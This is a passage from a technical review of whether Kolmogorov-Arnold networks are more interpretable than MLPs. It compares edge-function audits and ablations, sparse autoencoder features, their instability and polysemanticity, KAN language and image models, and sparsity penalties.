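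The next step is to rank edges by range, the difference between the highest and lowest points of each edge's curve on its grid. On a weather data set, zeroing the top 50 edges raised the forecasting error by 0.15 percent, while zeroing 50 random edges had no measurable effect.

But these edges account for little of what the KAN does. On weather data, removing the whole KAN correction raised the error by 6.9 percent. The top 50 edges accounted for only 2.1 percent of that increase, and the top 5,000 for 35 percent. On solar power data, removing the correction raised the error by about half, and the top 5,000 edges accounted for 7.8 percent of the increase. The three weather edges with the largest range all depend on the most recent patch and have distinctive shapes (an S-curve, an oscillation and a kink), but removing any one of them barely changed the error.

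Mysore also removed only the spline from each of the top 20 edges, keeping the SiLU base. On the weather data, this did 41 percent as much damage as zeroing the edges. The learned shapes therefore matter, but the fixed base seems to account for much of the edges' effect. On a data set where the gate had nearly closed, removing the splines did 6 percent as much damage as zeroing the edges.

On the weather data, removing the edges picked by range had at least 20 times the effect of removing those picked by the data-based ranking, even though range ignores which values real data produce. But the data-based ranking scored only 200 preselected edges, which did not include the three edges with the largest range, so the comparison does not show which ranking is better.

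Forecasts were about as accurate with an MLP correction as with the KAN, so the case for the KAN in this study rests on interpretability. The interventions show that particular edges affect the forecast, but they do not give those edges a meaning. Mysore acknowledges that edge functions are "not automatically human-semantic".

### Why researchers do not read neurons one at a time

In an MLP, the closest equivalent to reading one edge is to collect the inputs that most activate one neuron and look for a common theme. *How polysemantic can one neuron be?* (Anders, 2024) gives an early example of why this often fails. It used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to study a two-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. Neuron 703 was the most closely aligned neuron for 475 of those features, including ones for "Once upon a time" openings, excitement and verbs ending in "-ing".

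The number 475 overstates how much of each feature neuron 703 carries, because the neuron sometimes beat the next one by only a small margin. The features that Anders found easiest to label were not mostly aligned with any neuron. Someone looking only at neuron 703 would therefore see many features mixed together, and only a small part of most of them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the basic version of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, uses as a baseline, the encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of numbers z, and the decoder turns z into a reconstruction x′:

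z = ReLU( W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc )

x′ = W_dec z + b_pre

Each entry of z is the strength of one dictionary feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The two b terms are learned offsets. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The dictionary usually has more features than x has dimensions, so without the second term many combinations of features would reconstruct the same activation equally well. A common alternative, the TopK autoencoder, keeps only the k largest entries of z and does not need the second term.

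Suppose two neurons represent three features whose directions form a triangle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three. An autoencoder's encoder uses the same directions, with all offsets at zero. If only the second feature is present, with strength 0.8, the neurons' activations are (−0.4, 0.69). The encoder's sums are −0.4, 0.8 and −0.4, and ReLU turns them into 0, 0.8 and 0, so the autoencoder isolates the second feature even though it has no neuron of its own.

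The result is less accurate when features occur together. If the first and second features are both present with strength 0.8, this encoder outputs 0.4 for each. The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. With λ = 0.1, the loss for the single feature is lowest when the autoencoder outputs 0.75 instead of 0.8.

Real dictionaries also miss part of what a layer does. When Anders replaced the activations of the children's-story model with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's loss rose by about 25 percent, compared with 115 percent when the activations were removed.

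### From a feature to a label

The autoencoder provides directions without labels. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the standard way to label them. One language model reads text that strongly activates a feature and writes a short explanation, which serves as the label. Another language model uses the explanation to predict how the feature behaves on new text, and the accuracy of its predictions is the label's score.

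Rare features are hard to check this way. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only 0.01 percent of tokens (words or pieces of words). A random sample of 1,000 tokens would have about a 90 percent chance of containing no token that activates the feature, so an explanation that mentioned only Socrates could pass the test.

A stricter check is to suppress a feature, or add its direction to the activations, and see whether the output changes as expected from the label. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) uses several such tests, including one that measures whether suppressing the features linked to one class leaves other classes unaffected.

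A label that passes such tests describes what the network represents, which an edge plot does not. But the label is still a short description of a pattern in examples, and two people could reasonably describe the same pattern differently. An edge function avoids this ambiguity only because it doesn't describe meaning.

### Dictionaries that change between training runs

Training the same kind of autoencoder twice on the same activations can produce different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features across random seeds.

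Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for individual features. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. This looks better than Paulo and Belrose's 30 percent, but the model and dictionary are smaller, and the matching rule compares only decoder directions, whereas Paulo and Belrose also used the encoder.

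The unstable features are numerous, but they matter less than the stable ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction, removing stable ones did far more damage, even when they removed four times as many unstable ones to compensate for those features' lower activity. Unstable features from different runs also lay in roughly the same subspace. An autoencoder may therefore find the right region of activation space but divide it differently in each run, so the labels in that region depend on the seed.

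More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 percent. Autoencoders with a ReLU and the penalty above were much more stable. With about 62 features active at a time, 81 percent of their features were stable and only 0.3 percent were unstable. But they explained 83 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 percent for TopK autoencoders with 64 active features.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on smaller amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens from the language model Gemma 2 2B. Going from 5 million to 50 million tokens raised the share of strictly matched features from 2 to 29 percent for a variant of TopK, and from 28 to 47 percent for ReLU. Reconstruction was close to the reference with much less data, so good reconstruction does not show that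 the features are reproducible. In one loosely matched pair, the small-data feature was labeled as medical topics and its counterpart as mathematical expressions and code.

A plausible label doesn't show that a feature reflects something the network learned, either. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, some features still received high labeling scores. Their stability measure did distinguish the random network from a trained one, because almost none of the random network's features reappeared reliably.

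KANs also depend on random seeds. Liu and colleagues found different relations in the same data when they used two different seeds. Each seed produced a different network, which its edge plots described correctly, whereas two autoencoders that disagree give different descriptions of the same network.

### Dictionary features that remain polysemantic

Autoencoders can also learn features that mix several concepts. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, show that the training objective can reward this. They assume that the true concept directions are known, and measure the polysemanticity of a dictionary as

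P = average over features of ( 1 − largest squared cosine with any concept )

A feature that points exactly along one concept contributes 0, and one halfway between two perpendicular concepts contributes 0.5.

Suppose an autoencoder's dictionary has room for two features, only one of which can be active at a time. Concepts a and b have perpendicular directions of length 1. Among inputs containing at least one of them, 80 percent contain both, 10 percent only a, and 10 percent only b. With one feature for each concept, the autoencoder misses one whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.8. If it replaces the feature for b with one for "a and b together", it can reconstruct everything except b alone, and the error falls to at most 0.1. This more accurate dictionary has a polysemanticity of 0.25, compared with 0 for the first.

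The proofs assume simplified data, but the mechanism seems likely to apply more widely because many concepts in text occur together. Mencattini and colleagues also derived conditions that any valid measure of polysemanticity should meet, and tested existing measures against them on autoencoders for Gemma and GPT-2. No widely used measure clearly met them, and scores based on language-model labels did worse than much simpler scores.

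Zhang and Wang found a related problem in hundreds of autoencoders. The features that contribute most to the total activation tend to be less interpretable and more likely to duplicate one another. In a typical autoencoder, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, supplied about 7.8 percent of the total activation on an input. An average score that counts every feature equally can therefore overstate how interpretable the largest contributors are.

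Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, suggests that some polysemanticity persists because autoencoders treat activations as simple sums of features and ignore how features combine. Training an autoencoder together with a component for such combinations reduced reconstruction error by 41 percent on a three-billion-parameter language model. The component has a linear and a nonlinear part. The linear part alone reduced the distortion of the model's predictions by 50.9 percent, and the two parts together reduced it by 51.9 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from extra linear capacity, which gives little support to the idea that autoencoders mainly lacked a way to represent nonlinear combinations.

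### A weather-model dictionary with its own splines

Cheon's KAN-SAE instead replaces the autoencoder's encoder ReLU with a separate learned spline for each dictionary feature and keeps the decoder linear. Each spline acts on a weighted sum of all the activations, so the encoder is closer to an MLP layer with learned activation functions than to a KAN layer. Cheon uses it to study SONNY, a transformer weather model without edge functions.

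KAN-SAE had 975 "alive" features out of a possible 1,024, compared with 566 for an autoencoder with ReLU. An alive feature is a usable dictionary entry and does not necessarily correspond to an identified climate phenomenon. Cheon examines two features in detail, one for European heatwaves and one for typhoons in the western Pacific.

The counting rule makes the comparison hard to interpret. A KAN-SAE feature counts as alive if its largest spline coefficient has an absolute value of at least 1.4021, a threshold chosen to separate two groups of coefficients. This rule doesn't depend on whether the feature responds to data, so a feature could pass because its curve has large values in a range that real inputs never reach. In ordinary autoencoders, a feature usually counts as alive if it ever activates, a criterion Cheon treats as equivalent. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight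 Regularization* (2026) instead counts a feature as alive if the cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder directions exceeds 0.1. Applying one rule based on feature outputs to both dictionaries would make the comparison fairer.

Some evidence suggests that the difference is not only a matter of counting. The typical KAN-SAE feature was active on 51 of 53 test days, and the typical baseline feature on one. But a ReLU outputs exactly zero for every negative input, whereas a spline usually outputs at least a small value, so "active" may again mean different things. Cheon reports that KAN-SAE had 24 percent lower total feature strength and concludes that it uses fewer features at a time. Total strength does not show this, because many weak features can add up to less than a few strong ones.

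The baseline is also weak. It is a plain autoencoder with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, and Cheon describes no remedy for dead features, the ones that stop activating during training. Gerasimov and colleagues use a standard remedy, an added loss that trains inactive features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Without such a baseline, it is unclear how many of the extra features come from the splines. Cheon's baseline also reconstructed the activations slightly better than the model with splines, explaining 86.6 percent of their variance compared with 84.2 percent.

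The heatwave feature is the best evidence for the splines. Its activity peaked within 2 degrees of the centre of the June 2019 heatwave, while the baseline's best match peaked 51 degrees away. For the typhoon, both autoencoders came within 3 degrees. Cheon attributes the difference to a curve that stays near zero in ordinary weather and then rises sharply, which a ReLU supposedly cannot express. But a ReLU with a negative offset also stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. One heatwave is not enough to tell whether the spline or some other difference in training produced the better feature.

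Cheon then added the heatwave feature's direction to the weather model's activations. The largest addition raised the forecast temperature over Europe by an average of 1.42 degrees Celsius, with little change elsewhere. This is good evidence that the direction affects European temperatures in the model. The experiment does not test the spline, because it uses only the decoder direction, not the encoder.

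Learned curves could even make a dictionary feature more polysemantic. A feature with a U-shaped curve responds to both extremes of its input, which may represent unrelated kinds of weather. Of the 975 splines, 902 are convex, and convex curves can be U-shaped, but Cheon does not report how many are.

### Finding features in a KAN's own nodes

A researcher could also use both methods on the same network, by training an ordinary autoencoder on a KAN's node values and using the edge plots to study what happens to the features it finds. One language-model study has already combined KANs with autoencoders. Edge plots could also reveal range coding, which an autoencoder can miss. If an outgoing curve changes direction several times over the values that occur in real data, that would be a reason to check the node for range coding.

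Tracing a feature into the next layer is harder in a KAN than in an MLP. An MLP's next layer takes weighted sums of the activations, so each feature contributes to every sum in proportion to its strength. A KAN edge first applies a curve to the node's value, which already mixes the features together. Suppose a node's value is the sum of two features, each of strength 0.5, and the outgoing edge squares it. The edge outputs 1.0, but each feature alone would have produced 0.25. The remaining 0.5 comes from the two together, and the network doesn't determine how to divide it between them.

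Sparse features reduce this problem because they rarely occur together. Another option is to train the autoencoder on the outputs of the B-spline bumps and the SiLU base instead of the node values. The next layer is linear in those outputs, so the contributions of the dictionary features would add up as they do in an MLP. But the autoencoder would need a larger input, and its features would describe combinations of bump outputs instead of directions in the node values.

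## What has been found in language models built with edge functions

A transformer alternates between attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Researchers who build KANs into language models usually use them to replace the feed-forward blocks. Alves and Vicente have inspected such a model in the most detail. They measured the shape of every edge function in a small transformer and tested how much the edges matter, but they did not examine what the nodes represent.

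### An audit of 884,736 edges

Alves and Vicente's main model has six layers and about ten million parameters, and it represents each token with 384 numbers. They trained it on 57,000 short conversations with a fictional fish, using a vocabulary of only 2,393 tokens. Each feed-forward block is a single KAN layer with 384 inputs and 384 nodes, which gives 147,456 edges per block. Every edge has a cubic spline with a grid size of 2, plus the SiLU base.

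They evaluated each edge function at 200 points across its grid and scored how far it departs from a straight line. Alves, in *KAN for Language Models*, a set of slides about the project, gives the score as

NLS = ‖f − f_lin‖ / ‖f‖

where f_lin is the straight line closest to the curve f. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) A straight edge scores 0. Between −1 and 1, a ReLU scores about 0.35 and a parabola about 0.67.

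In the trained model, 87.8 percent of the edges scored above 0.1, the threshold for calling an edge nonlinear. Only 0.4 percent were inactive, with curves that stayed close to zero. Repeating this with three random seeds gave almost the same figures. The nonlinear share depends more on the threshold, since 97 percent of edges scored above 0.05 but only 67 percent scored above 0.2.

These numbers are weak evidence that training shaped the curves. A plain SiLU scores about 0.23 between −1 and 1, so an edge whose spline learned nothing would still count as nonlinear. Alves and Vicente also repeated the audit on BabyLM, a more varied collection of about ten million words, where 88.4 percent of the trained edges were nonlinear and 0.44 percent inactive. In their untrained control network of the same design, 88.7 percent were nonlinear and 0.52 percent inactive. The result therefore holds on a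 second corpus, but most of it was present before training.

The comparison with an MLP is also close. An MLP has no edge functions, so Alves and Vicente made substitute curves by varying one input of a feed-forward block, holding the other inputs at zero, and recording one output. The median nonlinearity was 0.281 for the KAN's edges and 0.268 for the MLP curves. The difference has a very small p-value, but Alves warns against relying on it because edges in the same layer share grids and are not independent. In a separate measurement, the first layer of the MLP had a median of 0.282, about the same as the KAN's edges.

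An MLP curve shows less than a KAN edge function, though, because its shape can change with the other inputs, while an edge function stays the same whatever the other inputs are. Take an MLP unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with x₁ between −1 and 1. Its response to x₁ bends at 0 when x₂ is 0, is a rising straight line when x₂ is 1, and is flat when x₂ is −1.

### Simple formulas at a coarse grid

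Alves and Vicente then tested how simple the curves are. They tried to fit each of the most active edges, apparently the top 50 in each layer, with one of six smooth formulas, and counted a fit as successful if it explained at least 99 percent of the curve's variance. They also used functional principal component analysis to look for a few standard curves whose weighted sums reproduce all the edges in a layer. Both results depend heavily on the grid size.

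| Grid size | Validation loss | Variance explained by four standard curves | Top edges fitted by a simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 91% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 75% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 3.02 | 62% | 1% |

At the coarsest grid, the values in the second-to-last column have little to do with learning. Each grid-2 edge is a weighted sum of five bumps and a SiLU, so six standard curves are always enough to reproduce every edge, and four explain 99.9 percent of the variance in an untrained network too. At grid 5, the figure is 91 percent for both the trained and untrained networks. Training seems to help only at grid 10, where the figure is 75 percent with training and 65 percent without.

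The formula fits are better evidence of learning. In untrained grid-2 networks, about 63 percent of the top edges matched a formula, and training raised this to between 93 and 97 percent. The increase on BabyLM was similar, from 64.3 to 92.8 percent. So training at this grid size makes the strongest edges smoother.

The effect disappears at finer grids. Alves and Vicente trained the finer-grid models for longer and consider the losses at grids 2, 5 and 10 comparable. That is generous, since the loss rises by 0.083 from grid 2 to grid 10, about seven times the gap between their grid-2 KAN and their MLP. Some of the roughness at grid 10 may come from poor optimisation, and the grid-20 model clearly failed to train. But formula fits drop most sharply between grids 2 and 5, from 97 to 18.7 percent, and the loss changes much less there.

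Range coding would produce rougher curves if several features shared a node and the outgoing edges had to separate them. Splines also become rougher when they fit noise. The audit cannot distinguish these explanations because it examines the curves without the values that pass through them when the model processes real text.

### Removing edges and removing neurons

To find out which edges matter, Alves and Vicente ranked them by activity and set the least active ones to zero. They measured activity as the root-mean-square height of an edge's curve over its grid. For comparison, they removed hidden neurons from an MLP version of the model, ranking the neurons by how strongly they respond to data. The table shows the increase in validation loss, starting from 0.282 for the KAN and 0.270 for the MLP.

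| Share removed | KAN edges, least active | KAN edges, random | MLP neurons, least active | MLP neurons, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 20% | 0.003 | 0.053 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.198 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| 40% | 0.020 | 0.591 | 0.029 | 0.043 |
| 50% | 0.073 | 1.591 | 0.088 | 0.236 |

The activity ranking works well and requires no data, because it is computed from the curves. But the MLP tolerates about as much pruning. For removals of up to 30 percent of the MLP's neurons, the choice of neurons hardly matters, and random removal did slightly less damage than removal by the ranking. Alves and Vicente therefore do not claim that easy pruning is special to KANs.

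Random removal hurts the KAN far more than the MLP. That could mean that the KAN's edges are less interchangeable than the MLP's neurons, but zeroing an edge also removes its average output, so part of the damage may come from the resulting shift in node values. The activity score also counts constant output, so a flat curve at height 3 scores as highly active even though it adds the same number for every input and carries no information.

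Alves and Vicente describe edges as "faithful, separable scalar functions" and contrast them with "entangled hidden units", which comes close to claiming that KANs are less polysemantic. Their audit supports the description of the edges, but it doesn't establish whether the number entering an edge, or the sum at a node, represents one feature. They say that claims about causal circuits would need separate interventions, and Alves lists maps of which tokens activate each edge as future work. Other researchers could attempt both using the project's trained models, which are collected in ACS-USP's *KAN-LM Study* (2026).

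*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes the neurons of a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories as specialising in syntactic patterns, characters' states and common storytelling conventions. Nobody seems to have published a comparable account of what the nodes of a KAN language model represent.

### What enters an edge

The first-layer edges in the scientific examples act on named quantities, but even the first KAN layer in Alves and Vicente's transformer acts on coordinates without names. An edge in a feed-forward block receives one coordinate of the residual stream, a vector of 384 numbers that the model keeps for each token. This vector starts as the token's embedding, and every attention and feed-forward block adds its output to it.

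Such a coordinate is unlikely to hold a single feature. The vocabulary has 2,393 tokens, too many for each to have its own coordinate, and the vector must also carry information that the attention blocks add from earlier tokens. If features have overlapping directions, each coordinate combines small contributions from many features.

Normalisation mixes the coordinates further. Before the vector enters the KAN layer, the model subtracts the mean of its coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. For example, the vector (3, 1, 0, 0) has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.22, so its first coordinate becomes 1.63. If the second coordinate rises from 1 to 3, the first becomes 1.0, although its original value is still 3. Each edge function therefore takes a single input that depends on the whole vector. The learned scales and offsets applied after this step do not remove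 this dependence.

The nodes' outputs have the same problem. The block adds the sum at node j to coordinate j of the running vector, which already contains what earlier blocks added. Even if a node computed exactly one feature, the edges in the next block would receive that feature combined with everything else in the coordinate.

One argument in the KAN's favour is that its edges bend each coordinate of the running vector separately. This makes the coordinates a privileged basis and may make features more likely to align with them. In a standard transformer, the coordinates are largely arbitrary because attention blocks and ordinary MLPs begin by taking weighted sums of them. With 384 coordinates and probably many more features, complete alignment is impossible, but partial alignment could still be greater in the KAN than in a standard transformer. Comparing alignment in the two models would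 directly test what edge functions change.

### Adding without combining

A feed-forward block made of a single KAN layer has a further limitation. Each node computes a sum of functions of single coordinates, so the layer cannot combine two coordinates by itself. Suppose one coordinate is 1 if the previous word was "not", another is 1 if the current word is "good", and the model needs a node that is 1 only when both are present. Call the two coordinates a and b. For any node that adds φ₁(a) and φ₂(b), the outputs satisfy

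y(1,1) − y(1,0) − y(0,1) + y(0,0) = 0

because every term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. For "a and b", the same expression equals 1. No choice of edge functions can close that gap. If the four cases are equally common, the best the node can do is miss by 0.25 in each of them.

*PolySAE*, by Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, describes a similar limit in sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations by adding features. A sum of "star" and "coffee" features cannot show whether they combine into "Starbucks" or merely occur in the same text.

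An MLP block has no such difficulty, since a hidden unit can add the features before applying the nonlinearity, as in ReLU(a + b − 1). A single-layer KAN block applies its edge functions before adding, so the features must be added earlier. An attention block or a previous KAN block could write a + b into one coordinate, t, of the running vector. An edge that computes ReLU(t − 1) would then output 1 only when both features are present. Normalisation can also make coordinates interact to some extent, though in a less controlled way.

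This creates an incentive to put two features into the same coordinate, which works against the incentive for alignment in the previous example. An MLP block can keep the mixture in its hidden layer, but a single-layer KAN block has no hidden layer, so the mixture has to appear in the running vector, which every later block takes as input. A feed-forward block with two KAN layers would avoid this limitation, because its hidden nodes could form the sum. The argument shows only that mixing would be useful, and how often trained models do it is unknown.

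### From autoencoder features to polynomials

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Adler, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) replaced a transformer's feed-forward blocks with KAN layers whose edge functions are polynomials. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations and traced the resulting features back to particular polynomials.

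The KAN language model reached a validation loss of 2.89 on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. This is nearly the same loss as that of a GPT-2 baseline with more parameters. In a case study, the researchers identified polynomials involved in processing sentiment, and they propose changing selected edge polynomials to alter the model's outputs.

KANs do offer something useful for this kind of tracing. Suppose an autoencoder acts on the node values y of one KAN layer, and its encoder gives node j the weight dⱼ for some feature. Leaving out constant offsets, the feature's strength before the encoder's own nonlinear function is

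Σⱼ dⱼ · yⱼ = Σᵢ ψᵢ(xᵢ), where ψᵢ(xᵢ) = Σⱼ dⱼ · φⱼᵢ(xᵢ)

All the edges leaving input i combine into a single curve ψᵢ, which gives that input's whole contribution to the feature. For example, if an input contributes x² to one node and x to another, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, its combined curve is 0.6x² + 0.8x, which adds 0.55 at x = 0.5. If the edge functions are polynomials, every ψᵢ is also a polynomial.

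An MLP has no exact equivalent of this decomposition, because its hidden units combine inputs before applying a nonlinear function. However, the decomposition covers only one KAN layer, and a layer with 384 inputs would still have 384 curves for each feature. Each curve would take one mixed coordinate of the residual stream as its input.

Adler and colleagues used an autoencoder, which is mild evidence against the most optimistic view of KANs, that every node plainly stands for one feature. If that were true, a researcher could instead search for a sentiment node and study the edges leading to it. But the choice of method does not prove that the nodes are polysemantic, because autoencoders are a standard tool that people can apply without first checking whether the units are already interpretable.

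A feature's decoder direction in the autoencoder should have one large entry and many small ones if the feature belongs to one node, and many entries of similar size if it is spread across the layer. Counting how many features fall into each group, in the KAN model and in the GPT-2 baseline, could help show whether edge functions bring features closer to single nodes. Adler and colleagues also report a tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy, but this is weak evidence about nodes, since the usual autoencoder objective creates such a tradeoff in any architecture.

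The sentiment case needs a similar check. Editing one edge polynomial affects everything that passes through that edge, so if the incoming coordinate carries both sentiment and verb tense, the edit can disturb both. A change in sentiment shows that the edge matters for sentiment, but to suggest that the edge is dedicated to sentiment, the edit would also have to leave unrelated outputs unchanged.

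### The most accurate variants share their curves

Alves and Vicente also compared KAN variants with MLPs in language models. For the main comparison, they trained four kinds of feed-forward block on BabyLM, using ten random seeds and about 13.8 million parameters for each. SwiGLU is a common modern MLP in which one set of units scales the outputs of another. BLiMP tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

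| Feed-forward block | Validation loss | BLiMP accuracy | BLiMP supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 3.770 | 63.0% | 54.1% |
| KAN with Chebyshev polynomials | 3.781 | 62.8% | 54.0% |
| KAN with rational functions | 3.800 | 63.1% | 54.0% |
| Standard MLP | 3.820 | 62.4% | 54.4% |

The KAN variants have reliably lower loss, but they do not score consistently higher on the tests. The rational KAN scores 0.7 points higher than the standard MLP on BLiMP and 0.4 points lower on the supplement. On EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge, every model performs at chance.

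The table omits the audit's B-spline KAN, whose edges Alves and Vicente could inspect individually. On a faster version of the benchmarks, that model scored about 59 percent on BLiMP, while the four models above scored about 63. It also took about twice as long as the MLP to generate text. Two other variants with a separate function on every edge also scored about 59 percent. The two KANs in the table share each curve among many edges and are nearly MLPs, with the same pair of weight matrices.

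Tests on larger models have not reversed this pattern. At about 125 million parameters, a transformer with a small network on every edge had a perplexity of 20.96, against 16.58 for an MLP (lower is better). At 286 million, the rational KAN also did worse than a SwiGLU model after the same number of training steps. Both comparisons used single, fairly short runs. *Wrapping Up KALLM* (2025), a project report from the open-source office of the University of California, Santa Cruz, reports a more positive result: replacing the final feed-forward blocks of a 135-million-parameter model with polynomial KANs kept performance within the baseline range. Barez and colleagues nevertheless judge that nobody has yet convincingly demonstrated KANs at the scale of large language models.

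### Grouped functions in the Kolmogorov-Arnold Transformer

The rational variant comes from Yang and Wang (2025), in *Kolmogorov Arnold Transformer*, who developed it for image recognition. They wanted to avoid the cost of a separate spline on every edge, so they divide a layer's inputs into groups, eight by default, and give each group one learned curve. An edge from input i to node j computes

wⱼᵢ · F_g(xᵢ)

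where g is the group that input i belongs to and wⱼᵢ is an ordinary weight. The shared curve is a rational function, one polynomial divided by another:

F(x) = (a₀ + a₁x + … + a₅x⁵) / (1 + |b₁x + … + b₄x⁴|)

The denominator is never less than 1, which keeps the function finite. All groups share the same numerator, but each has its own denominator, so 38 coefficients describe all the curves in a layer. In a layer with 384 inputs, 48 inputs share each curve.

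Since the curve no longer depends on the destination node, the layer can apply F to each input once and then multiply the results by a weight matrix. Yang and Wang call this "a specialized MLP" with learned activation functions before the weights. Every connection leaving a node carries the same curve, scaled by that connection's weight. Anyone who wants to know what a unit represents therefore has to study an activation that the unit sends to every destination, as in a standard network.

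Sharing also prevents individual edges from decoding a range code. The curves that recover a and b from a node holding 2a + b are not scaled copies of each other, so separating the two features would take several nodes in combination, as in an MLP.

The similarity is close enough that Yang and Wang can copy weights from a trained vision transformer. In each feed-forward block, which has two of their layers, they set the first layer's curve to the identity function and fit the second layer's curve to the old activation function. The copied block then computes almost the same values as the original MLP. The new model therefore starts its further training with any polysemantic neurons the original had, and nothing in the grouped design specifically encourages it to separate their features.

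The design works well as an image classifier. On ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, the smallest model reached 74.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.7 percent for an MLP version with the same number of parameters. Starting the smallest model from copied weights raised its accuracy to 75.7 percent. But an ordinary MLP with a learned rational activation reached 73.6 percent, which is nearly half of the 1.9-point gain over the standard MLP, without the grouped KAN design.

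Plain KAN layers did much worse in the same comparison. The smallest model reached 64.9 percent accuracy despite having more than twice as many parameters, and the largest failed to train. Later results are better. *Hyb-KAN ViT* (2025) reports 82.6 percent for a small model, Eff-KAN ViT-S, compared with 78.5 percent for a vision transformer with about half as many parameters. The poor accuracy in early experiments therefore doesn't mean that KAN layers cannot work in image models, but these results do not show what individual nodes respond to.

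### Image representations

Image models would be good for studying nodes, because researchers can look at the pictures that activate each one. No published study of an image KAN seems to have done this systematically. The closest work examines whole representations. *Neuromanifold Regularized KANs for Shape fair Feature Representations* (2025) addresses image models' tendency to rely on texture instead of shape. One of its tests uses images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. It finds a lower "shape spread" in the representations of a KAN with an added constraint on its complexity.

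The distances between representations cannot be used to tell whether single nodes are monosemantic. Rotating the node values would leave the distance between any two images' representations unchanged, but it could turn a shape node and a texture node into two nodes that each mix shape and texture. A researcher would have to vary shape and texture separately and record each node's response to detect this mixing.

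## Whether the edge functions or the sparsity does the work

Liu and colleagues got their most readable KANs, including the multiplication network, by training with a penalty that shrinks edges toward zero and then pruning the nodes that no longer mattered. They call pruned KANs "much more interpretable than non-pruned ones". A network with six edges is fairly easy to read whatever its edges compute, so sparsity may explain much of the readability that people attribute to the edge functions.

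### The sparsity penalty

A common way to make an MLP sparse is to penalise the absolute size of its weights, known as an L1 penalty. A KAN has a function where an MLP has a weight, so Liu and colleagues define the size of an edge as its average absolute output over N inputs:

|φ| = (1/N) Σₛ |φ(xₛ)|

The L1 term for a layer, |Φ|, is the sum of these sizes over all its edges. They found that this term was not enough for KANs and added an entropy term:

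S = −Σₑ pₑ ln pₑ, where pₑ = |φₑ| / |Φ|

Here pₑ is edge e's share of the layer's total. The training loss is the prediction error plus

λ ( μ₁ Σ |Φ| + μ₂ Σ S )

with both sums running over the layers. The constant λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and μ₁ and μ₂ are usually 1. The table shows four ways to divide the same total size among four edges.

| Edge sizes | L1 term | Entropy | Sum |
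|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 1.39 | 2.39 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.94 | 1.94 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.69 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The L1 term is the same in every row, while the entropy falls as the activity concentrates on fewer edges.

A KAN can also lower the L1 term without becoming sparser. If the output of every edge into a hidden layer shrinks to a tenth, and every outgoing curve is compressed horizontally by a factor of ten, the network computes the same function. The L1 term for the incoming edges falls to a tenth, while the term for the outgoing edges stays the same because their outputs haven't changed. In an MLP with ReLU units, smaller incoming weights would require larger outgoing ones, which would add to the penalty. This may partly explain why KANs need the entropy term, which depends only on each edge's share of the layer's total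 L1 norm.

### From fifteen edges to a formula

After training, Liu and colleagues remove every hidden node whose largest incoming edge or largest outgoing edge has a size of 0.01 or less. The user can then replace a remaining curve with a known function f by fitting four constants:

y ≈ c · f(a · x + b) + d

They demonstrate the procedure on exp(sin(πx) + y²), starting from a [2,5,1] KAN with 15 edges. Four of the five hidden nodes were unnecessary, and removing them left a [2,1,1] network with three edges. Its curves looked like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. After the user fixed those three functions and trained the remaining constants, the network reproduced the original formula.

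The only hidden node in this network computes sin(πx) + y². If x and y are unrelated, the node mixes two unrelated quantities, and pruning left no second node to represent one of them. The network is readable because only two edges enter the node and both edge functions have familiar shapes.

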